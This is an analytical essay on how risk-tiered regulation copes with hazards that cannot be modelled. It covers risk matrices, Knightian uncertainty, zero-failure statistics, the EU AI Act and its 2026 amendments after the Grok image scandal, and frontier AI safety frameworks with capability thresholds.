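# How well risk-tiered regulation handles hazards that cannot be modelled

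## Risk tiers, and three reasons a hazard resists modelling

Under risk-tiered regulation, regulators sort products, sites or uses into levels of danger, or risk tiers, and set stricter duties for the higher tiers. The approach is familiar from medical devices and chemical plants, and governments turned to it early for artificial intelligence (AI). Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, found it in both the European Commission's draft AI Act and draft guidance that the US Office of Management and Budget issued in 2020.

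Risk tiers are attractive because they concentrate inspectors and compliance money where harm is most likely or would be worst. Their weakness is that someone must judge how likely and how severe a harm is before assigning a system to a tier, and for some hazards nobody can make that judgement well. There may be too little data, the system may be too complex, or the outcome may depend on what an attacker chooses to do.

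### From hazard to duty

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as an AI model able to help write malware. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, a definition the AI Act shares with international safety standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual stages of managing risk: set the scope and the criteria, identify what could go wrong, analyse likelihood and consequences, compare the result with the criteria, and reduce the risk until it is acceptable. Under a tiered rule, a regulator does much of this once for a whole class of systems and writes the result into law.

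For AI that controls traffic lights, for example, the regulator first identifies hazards, such as software that shows green in two crossing directions. Estimates of how often that would happen and how many people it would hurt then determine the system's tier. The tier sets the firm's duties, such as testing the software before release and having an operator who can override it. Some risk remains after the firm has met every duty, and the regulator accepts it. The US guidance acknowledges that nobody can eliminate all risk.

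The arithmetic underneath is short:

expected harm = probability × severity

A fault with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing £10 million of damage has an expected harm of £10,000 a year. So does a fault with a 1-in-10 chance of causing £100,000. Few assessors have figures that good, and many use a risk matrix instead, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The axes can hold words or numbers. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a likelihood band may be as loose as "once per year on one site" or as exact as a range between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from a National Health Service trust in England, has five steps on each axis. Staff multiply the two scores and read off a grade:

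| Consequence | Rare (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Almost certain (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (worst) | 5 moderate | 10 high | 15 extreme | 20 extreme | 25 extreme |
| 4 | 4 moderate | 8 high | 12 high | 16 extreme | 20 extreme |
| 3 | 3 low | 6 moderate | 9 high | 12 high | 15 extreme |
| 2 | 2 low | 4 moderate | 6 moderate | 8 high | 10 high |
| 1 (least) | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 moderate | 5 moderate |

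The top row matters most for hazards that are hard to model. A harm of the worst kind counts as a moderate risk if it is rare, high if it is unlikely and extreme if it is possible. An assessor who cannot tell "rare" from "possible" therefore cannot choose between three of the four grades, even if they know exactly how severe the harm would be.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from the car industry, where engineers score a hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, and the total determines the safety level a component must meet. Moving a borderline case from the top level to the next one down can halve the development effort. Engineers may measure exposure by how often a situation arises or by how long it lasts, and switching between the two can change the score entirely.

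### How a matrix can misrank hazards

A matrix can rank hazards differently from the formula, even though it resembles a coarse version of it. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Cox also showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless", doing worse than a random ranking, when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe events tend to be rarer.

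Suppose an assessor scores hazards for frequency and severity from 0 to 1, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. The assessor splits each scale at 0.5 to make a grid of four cells, rating a hazard "low" if both scores are low and "medium" if exactly one is high. A hazard with frequency 0.60 and severity 0.15 is rated medium, and its expected harm is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09. A hazard with frequency 0.40 and severity 0.35 is rated low, but its expected harm is 0.14. In this example, every medium hazard has an expected harm below 0.125, and every low hazard has 0.125 or more. An assessor who used the grid to decide which of two such hazards was worse would therefore always be wrong, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

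A risk matrix cannot sort hazards exactly by expected harm, because hazards with equal expected harm lie on a curve, while the cells of a grid have straight sides. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), an exposition on a management blog, explains how this affects the rating of rare catastrophes. Cox set three modest conditions, which were that everything in the top category be riskier than everything in the bottom one, that a small change in the inputs never move a hazard directly from bottom to top, and that equal risks get the same colour at the two extremes. Any matrix that meets all three must put its entire lowest-probability row in the lowest category, however severe the harm, because that row runs down to zero probability and so always contains some hazards with almost no expected harm. If somebody wrongly guesses that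 a catastrophe has a tiny probability, the matrix will put it in the lowest category too.

Krisper restates an example from Cox using real units. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first would be a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

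How often this happens in practice is less clear. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) applied a matrix to twelve infection hazards from blood transfusion in Canada, where frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The matrix ranked the real hazards in the right order, though its "low" category included risks that differed a thousandfold. Misranking appeared only when they added artificial data points fitted to the same pattern. The matrix rated some of these "medium" even though their expected harm was far lower than that of a virus rated "low". They advised using a matrix to inform decisions but not to drive them. That seems reasonable for blood infections, where case counts exist, but is less reassuring for hazards whose frequency is itself a guess.

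Krisper would replace risk matrices with ranges and probability distributions. This would fix the misranking but would not add a missing hazard, and Krisper admits that an incomplete list of factors is a hard problem for numerical methods too.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either from calculation (as with dice) or from past statistics (as with house fires). An insurer can then pool the instances and replace an unpredictable loss with a steady cost. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, usually because the situation is nearly unique.

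Knight assumed that people at least know what might happen. The policy scholar Andy Stirling dropped that assumption. In Stirling's *Keep it complex* (2010), incomplete knowledge comes in four kinds, and *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* explains the two scales that separate them, knowledge of the possible outcomes and knowledge of their likelihoods:

| | Likelihoods well understood | Likelihoods poorly understood |
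|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes well understood** | Risk | Uncertainty |
| **Outcomes poorly understood or in dispute** | Ambiguity | Ignorance |

Airline safety and the spread of familiar diseases fall under risk, where Stirling grants that ordinary risk methods often work. Ambiguity arises when experts disagree about which question to ask, such as whether a genetically modified crop is safe or whether it is worse than what farmers grow now. Ignorance covers harms that nobody has anticipated. Stirling's example is the damage to the ozone layer from a group of chemicals that had seemed inert and benign.

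*Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* presents the philosopher Dominic Roser's argument that the distinction between risk and uncertainty is irrelevant in practice. Roser holds that policymakers nearly always have some probability, if only a subjective one, and should use even a poor one if it is the best available. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* takes the opposing view that strict uncertainty means having no firm basis for a probability, and that a method which can always produce a number does not supply that basis. Roser is probably right about a single decision-maker, for whom a weak estimate is better than none. But a regulator has to use the estimate to justify duties that fall on others, and two competent assessors with different hunches may put the same system in different tiers.

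Hazards differ in how far they can be modelled. Knight wrote that the difference between an opinion and a true probability "is not absolute", because even judgements show some regularity when enough of them are grouped. Walker and colleagues divide uncertainty into five levels, which *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* presents alongside the schemes of Knight and Stirling. Deep uncertainty is the far end of such a scale, where nobody can confidently give probabilities or even list the possible outcomes.

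Under a tiered rule, a practical test of how far along the scale a hazard lies is whether all defensible estimates of its risk fall within one tier. Tiers are wide, so even rough estimates can be good enough. Mature fields can fail this test. Stirling collected 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, many of which reported little or no uncertainty. Their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

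### Little data

If a system has run for years without a serious failure, that record is evidence of safety, and a simple calculation shows how strong the evidence is. If the chance of failure in a year is p, the chance of getting through n independent system-years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is very nearly 3/n, an approximation that holds for n above about 30. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record of this length would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting zero deaths from new keyhole operations. With no deaths in 100 operations, the death rate could still be as high as 3%.

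Under this rule, a tester needs about 30,000 failure-free system-years (the exact figure is 29,956) to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 years. That could mean 1,000 systems for 30 years or 30,000 systems for one. The calculation assumes that the systems are independent and their surroundings don't change. Thirty thousand copies of one program are not independent, because they share the same flaws and can all fail from a common cause. Even 50% confidence requires about 6,900 system-years, which is still a lot for a product that its maker replaces every few months.

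Self-driving cars illustrate the problem. In the United States, about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the fatality rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years, or longer if the cars were safer than human drivers. Google's test fleet had then driven about 1.3 million miles.

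Even before testing a new machine, an engineer may know a great deal about its parts or about older machines like it, and this knowledge makes the rule less strict. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge in the calculation as a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the analyst believes before seeing the data. It also warns against treating the cautious upper bound as the estimate, because this can distort later decisions. When the data are few, however, the result depends mostly on the prior, so people with different priors reach different answers from the same failure-free record.

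Technology can weaken this obstacle further. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed two decades of argument over aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, proof would take three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine. They noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubt then shifted to whether the simulator and the program that checks the results were trustworthy. They rejected the idea of a fixed limit on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate, since the limit changes with the system, the evidence and the state of knowledge.

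### Complexity

To compute a system's expected harm, an analyst lists the ways it can go wrong, multiplies the probability of each by its severity, and adds up the results. Any harmful outcome missing from the list makes the total too low, and more data on the listed outcomes would not correct the error. Suppose the list holds one accident with a 1-in-100 chance of costing £1 million, which gives an expected harm of £10,000. If the system can also fail in a way that nobody has thought of, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of costing £1 billion, the true figure is £110,000.

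Complex systems produce such omissions because their parts interact. A machine with 100 components has 4,950 pairs of components and 161,700 groups of three, and a combination may be dangerous even when each part works as designed. Scientific progress can also uncover new uncertainties while it settles old ones, as *The social amplification of risk framework* points out.

General-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, are harder still to assess. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) argues that an assessor needs to know what a system might do, whom it might affect and how vulnerable those people are. That may be feasible for a narrow system in a controlled setting, but users of a general-purpose model keep finding new uses for it, so all three remain uncertain. The workings of most such models are also opaque, and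 their record of real use is short.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, lies beyond Knight's uncertainty. Knight's decision-maker can list the possible events but doesn't know their probabilities. A drug regulator is in a better position still, because doctors know what liver damage looks like, what it costs and how to test for it, even when the drug is new. Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can complete such a list for frontier AI. They propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses, repeating the process to identify events nobody had imagined. They accept that this cannot remove the problem. It is hard to say how much it would help, since nobody can count the scenarios that remain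 unwritten.

### Intent

Stronger walls reduce the damage from an earthquake without changing its probability, so an engineer can estimate the two separately and multiply them. In what follows, an intent-driven incident is harm that someone causes on purpose and whose form can change in response to defences. The probability of such an incident depends partly on the defences in place, and past frequencies reflect how attackers behaved against the old ones.

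In a hypothetical case, an attacker stands to gain $100 from a successful attack, pays $20 to attempt one, and succeeds half the time. The expected profit is $30, so the attack goes ahead. The defender then cuts the chance of success to 15%. An analyst who assumes the number of attacks will stay the same will predict 70% less harm. But the attacker now expects to lose $5 and may give up, in which case the harm falls to zero. The attacker may instead find another way in or another target, with a 40% chance of success, in which case the harm falls by only 20%. The effect of the security measure therefore depends on a decision the attacker has not yet made.

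Misuse can be easy to foresee but hard to assign a probability. Zanotti and colleagues observe that once a model can write code, anyone can foresee that somebody will jailbreak it (trick it into bypassing its safeguards) to produce malware, but they see no clear way to estimate the probability before the model is in wide use. Tests in which people play the attacker give only a partial answer, because each test covers one set of people using one model at one time. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams planned a biological attack and access to a language model made little appreciable difference. They ask whether the same teams might later have converged on a deadlier weapon or found other uses for the model. According to Ziosi and colleagues, methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

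Severity is often easier to estimate than probability. Carpenter and colleagues quote a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to report what they would lose if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium exploded on a named street corner in Atlanta. An insurer can answer from a map and a list of policies, without estimating how likely the bomb is, and a government can use the answer to plan.

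Regulators and planners have had to act on hazards like these all the same, in AI and software and, before that, in chemical security, nuclear power and pandemic planning. Four questions allow a comparison between such different cases:

- What sets the tier? It may be the use of a system, its abilities, the computation that went into it or the material on a site, and each of these stands in for risk with more or less success.
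- What could nobody estimate, and was the obstacle little data, complexity or intent?
- What did the people responsible do instead of estimating it?
- What happened afterwards, where enough time has passed to tell?

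## The EU AI Act, where the use sets the tier

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, assigns most AI systems to tiers by their intended use. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk regardless of how well it does so, while a spam filter built with the same techniques is subject to almost no requirements.

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines risk in the standard way, but its definition of "intended purpose" has more effect on which tier a system falls into. The intended purpose is the use that a provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider is the firm or public body that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

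### The levels and their dates

Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* lists four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Most systems are minimal risk. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts spam filters and computer games in this tier. General-purpose AI models have separate rules, with extra duties for the most capable.

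The start dates changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect. The Commission had proposed the amendments in 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law.

| Class | What puts a system there | Example | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A list of practices in Article 5 | Social scoring | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for two new bans on sexual material |
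| High-risk (listed use) | A list of uses in Annex III | Ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk (product) | A safety role in a product that needs outside assessment under EU law | AI in some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited risk | A list of transparency duties in Article 50 | Chatbots, deepfakes | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks from generators already on sale |
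| Minimal risk | Everything else | Spam filters | No tier-specific duties |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Capabilities, presumed from training computation | The largest language models | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |

The legislature postponed the two sets of high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The high-risk tier, which carries most of the Act's duties, therefore has no track record yet.

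### Finding the tier without a probability

A firm finds its software's tier by checking it against lists. Suppose the software ranks job applicants. Article 5 doesn't ban this use, and the software has no safety role in a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device. The firm then checks the list of uses that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces as *Annex III*. It covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts, and under employment it lists systems for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons". The firm can therefore classify the software as high-risk without estimating how many good applicants it will reject or how much a rejection would harm them.

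The legislature distinguished between some closely related uses in this list. It included scoring a person's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud, and recognising a face in a crowd but not checking that someone is who they claim to be.

Under Article 6, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it falls under a listed use, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment before sale and register the system. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so the recruitment firm probably could not use it. The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* describes draft guidelines that already reflected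 the postponement, which lawmakers agreed only in May.

Because the Act sorts uses by list rather than by estimated risk, two assessors with different hunches about probability would still put the recruitment software in the same tier. The firm also knows its duties before it builds anything or collects any data, and it cannot lower its tier by skewing an estimate, as Krisper's car engineers could.

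A provider can still slant its description of a product, because it writes the intended purpose itself. In 2026 the legislature guarded against this for safety components, which count as such if their failure would endanger health or safety, whatever the provider calls them. Annex III has no similar safeguard, although a company that puts someone else's general-purpose tool to a listed use takes on the provider's duties.

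The larger problem is that a list covers only the uses its drafters thought to include. A general-purpose chatbot or image editor has no single purpose and may match no entry, however much harm its users could do with it. A list is also coarse. The Act puts software that ranks applicants for a café in the same tier as software that screens applicants for a whole national health service.

### Where estimation comes back

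Probability becomes part of the assessment again once a system is classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of the intended purpose, estimate the risks of both that purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and revise its analysis as data come in from real use. It must reduce the risks until the remaining risk, for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". Before sale, it must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance.

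Foreseeable misuse means use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour a provider could reasonably foresee. A provider can list a form of misuse without knowing how often it will happen, which helps with hazards that depend on intent. Article 9 is less clear about what the provider must then do. One paragraph ties countermeasures to the risks of the intended purpose, while another refers to all the risks the provider has evaluated. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, more clearly extends countermeasures to misuse.

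Suppose the recruitment firm tests its software on 1,000 women and 1,000 men whom human recruiters had found qualified. The software rejects 120 of the women and 80 of the men, so its error rates are 12% and 8%. The firm can measure this gap of four percentage points, but Article 9 gives no figure for deciding whether it is acceptable. The missing technical standards were supposed to help providers with such questions, and their absence is a large part of why the duties are late.

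### Changing the list

The Commission can amend Annex III without new legislation. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, it may add a use that falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. It must consider eleven criteria, among them how widely people use the system, what harm it has already caused, whether those affected can opt out, and what benefits it brings. None of these criteria requires a number, and the Commission compares a new use with those already listed rather than with a fixed level of risk. It may also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a change, and either can extend that period by three months.

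The Commission cannot use this power to add a ninth area or a new prohibition, both of which need a full legislative procedure. Article 7 is also in the postponed part of the Act, so it does not apply until December 2027, according to the same site.

### A threshold for general-purpose models

A list of uses works poorly for a model that has thousands of them, so the legislature classified general-purpose models by capability instead. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in about twelve days. Providers of these models must evaluate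 them and reduce systemic risks, and can follow a Code of Practice to show compliance.

A compute threshold of this kind has the practical advantage that a developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before the model exists, when nobody can yet test what it can do. A provider may contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm blog post, it must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. If doubt remains, the model therefore stays in the stricter class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

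Training computation becomes a worse measure of danger as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below the threshold, with the same abilities. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. A harder problem is that the definition of high-impact capabilities compares models with one another. Once better models exist, a model that can help write malware no longer matches the most advanced ones, even though it is no safer than before.

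### Grok's sexual images

In late December 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, became able to edit pictures on Musk's social network X. Users could give it a photograph of a real person and a short instruction and get back a sexualised version. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe a very large number of such images of women and girls. European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online* reports that they spread fastest around New Year's Eve. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

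None of the Act's demanding tiers covered the image editor. Annex III has no entry for image generation. The Commission confirmed in a March 2026 letter that Article 5 did not ban it either, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The limited-risk tier includes a duty to label deepfakes, but a label would have done little for the people in the pictures, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says the duty starts on 2 August 2026.

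The rules for general-purpose models already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. They also suit this harm badly, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and small "nudification" apps can also make a nude image from a photograph of a clothed person.

Even if its Article 7 power had been available, the Commission could not have used it to close the gap, because making sexual images of strangers falls under none of the eight areas in Annex III.

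Nobody could have predicted how many people would misuse the tool in its first week, because that depended on what users chose to do. But the kind of harm was well known. In May 2024, a month before adopting the AI Act, EU lawmakers adopted a directive on violence against women that requires member states to criminalise sharing manipulated sexual images without consent. Michael McNamara, who co-leads the European Parliament's AI group, said negotiators had not expected such images to spread so fast, according to a Politico report relayed in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*.

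European authorities turned to other laws, mainly the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published by then mentioned Grok. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or closely enough related that X had to assess it. The Commission was still investigating in early December 2026. It had fined X €120 million under the DSA a year earlier, but Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, attribute that fine to other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks.

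The DSA requires platforms to judge their own risks, which the AI Act's lists spare providers from doing. X left the relevant product out of its assessment and rated the relevant harm as low. A more honest assessor would have done better, but might still have underestimated a form of misuse with no history on the platform.

The episode led to a change in the AI Act. Under public pressure, xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then restricted it for everyone in places where such images are illegal. The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics found ways around the restrictions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Euronews (2026) reports that on 7 May EU lawmakers agreed to ban nudification apps through the omnibus, which was already under negotiation.

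The omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5, one on realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent and one on child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them if it sells a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks them if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without significant technical modification. Users such as businesses break them only if they use a system to make such material.

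The second test suits a general tool better than the original tiers did. The provider's stated purpose no longer decides whether the tool is lawful, so the same image editor can be lawful with good safeguards and unlawful without them. Grok needed only a photograph and a few words to produce the images, so a regulator would have little trouble showing that they were reproducible, and the dispute would be about safeguards. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter.

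The test also lets someone assess safeguards without predicting how many users will attempt misuse. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A tester can try 1,000 known tricks on an image editor and count how many work. New tricks will appear, so the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

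The prohibitions have applied only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know how they will work. The Commission's AI Office will enforce them for systems built into very large platforms, but it will start from the platform's own risk assessment under the DSA. X left Grok out of a report of this kind.

### Criticisms and replies

A common complaint is that the Act requires numbers nobody has. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act* notes that "risk" implies quantities, but the Act applies the word to fundamental rights, which call for qualitative judgement. The problem is worse for language models, because neither a provider nor an outside auditor can list all their uses. The best reply is that a high-risk system has a defined purpose, and its provider can measure its errors when used for that purpose, as in the recruitment example. Such measurement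 works for accuracy and many kinds of bias, but much less well for misuse, and hardly at all for a general-purpose model before anyone has built it into a product.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski objects on more basic grounds in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), arguing that risk regulation works best on problems people can quantify and struggles with harms they cannot, such as harms to rights. Regulators who take this approach tend to look for ways to fix a technology instead of asking whether people should use it at all. They can also present policy choices as if they were technical ones, and risk regulation usually does little to compensate people who have been hurt.

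The objection is partly right about the AI Act. If somebody uses AI to undress a woman in a photograph, she is no better off because this happened to only one user in 10,000, and the Act gives her no claim to damages. But Article 5 bans some uses outright, and the Act's lists of uses are policy choices that an elected parliament made in public. Kaminski's worry applies more strongly to Article 9, under which providers and standards bodies will decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and may present their decision as a technical one.

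In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers argues that the Act is not risk-based enough because the legislature fixed its categories in advance, making limited use of empirical evidence and not properly weighing risks against benefits. The criteria in Article 7 partly address this, since they include reported harm and expected benefit, but they govern only later changes to the list. Stirling's collection of energy studies suggests that evidence might not have settled the original list anyway. Where evidence does exist, though, Ebers has a good case for using it, and the Act allows the Commission to do so.

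*Taking AI Risks Seriously* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2023) argues that the Act's categories can misjudge the size of a risk because they depend on broad fields of application. The paper borrows a model from climate science, in which risk arises from the interaction of a hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and the response. It proposes applying the tiers to specific scenarios instead of whole fields.

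The Grok case supports their diagnosis. An image editor on one person's computer is a hazard, but Grok's had weak safeguards and was attached to a social network that could show the edited image to the victim's friends and colleagues within minutes. The AI Act had no tier for that combination. Their remedy is less convincing for deliberate misuse, because someone would have to write the scenarios and estimate their size, and under the DSA X had that job.

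Defenders of the tiers can accept much of this and still argue that rough legal categories are better than a refined assessment that few firms could carry out and few regulators could check. The legislature can correct the categories where they are wrong. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, McNamara described the omnibus as "preserving the AI Act's architecture" while securing the new ban.

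The correction was quick by European standards. Lawmakers adopted the ban just over six months after the images began to spread, and it applied about five months later. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. But lawmakers were lucky that a suitable bill was already moving through Parliament. The Commission had also had an earlier opportunity. About half a year before the Grok images appeared, it held a consultation on whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices needed amending, to which Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, responded.

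The defence is therefore stronger for some uses than others. A biased recruitment tool does harm over years, which gives researchers time to document the problem and the Commission time to change the list. Grok's users produced thousands of abusive images within days, and a later amendment could not undo them. When so many people can abuse a tool so quickly, a requirement for working safeguards at launch, like the one lawmakers added in 2026, can prevent harm that an updated list of uses would come too late to stop.

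## Frontier AI safety frameworks, where capability sets the tier

The AI Act's list of uses suits general-purpose models badly, and training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The companies that build the most capable models measure this more directly, by testing whether a model can do specific dangerous tasks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If it can, they tighten their safeguards. They set out these rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December.

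### Testing ability instead of estimating harm

The harm that a model adds through misuse depends on how many people try, how much the model helps them and how bad a success would be:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × severity

Nobody can estimate well how many people will attempt a biological attack. But a company can test a model's knowledge and skill before release, and so learn something about how much the model would help someone who tried. The company sets a capability threshold at the level where it thinks this help would be large enough to require stronger safeguards. It doesn't have to estimate how many people will try, though it does assume that some would.

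Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred people in the world with the necessary expertise.

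OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with "High" capability before releasing it. For a model with "Critical" capability, the company must also do so during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical as the ability to open unprecedented ones. The levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version of that company's framework, which covers more kinds of risk. The company updated it in April 2026.

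Some abilities are hard to define, let alone test. Anthropic has conceded that one of its thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model can reach it by doubling the rate of AI progress. If computation and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined progress is ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is 81-fold. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help.

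### The EU Code of Practice

The companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but the EU now expects similar ones from any company whose model falls into the AI Act's systemic-risk class. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. California law also requires such frameworks.

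Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company first identifies the systemic risks of its AI model and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm. It then builds a risk model for each risk, setting out the steps from hazard to harm. For a biological attack, the steps might run from finding instructions to obtaining materials, producing the agent and releasing it. The company tests how much its AI model would help with these steps and estimates the probability and severity of harm in words, scores or numbers.

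Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has fixed in advance. These normally include risk tiers defined by what the AI model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it or hold the model back.

The Code therefore calls for an estimate of probability but bases the tier on capability. This makes it workable for hazards that nobody can quantify, but one company can comply far less rigorously than another. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template based mainly on the Code and warned that it did not think following the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

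In May 2026, OpenAI announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document separate from its own Preparedness Framework, to show how its practices meet the Code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework depends on legal compute thresholds, whereas the Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently.

### The May 2025 decision

Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. The company changed this in October 2024 because fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It now had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If it could not, it had to apply the stricter safeguards, even without evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

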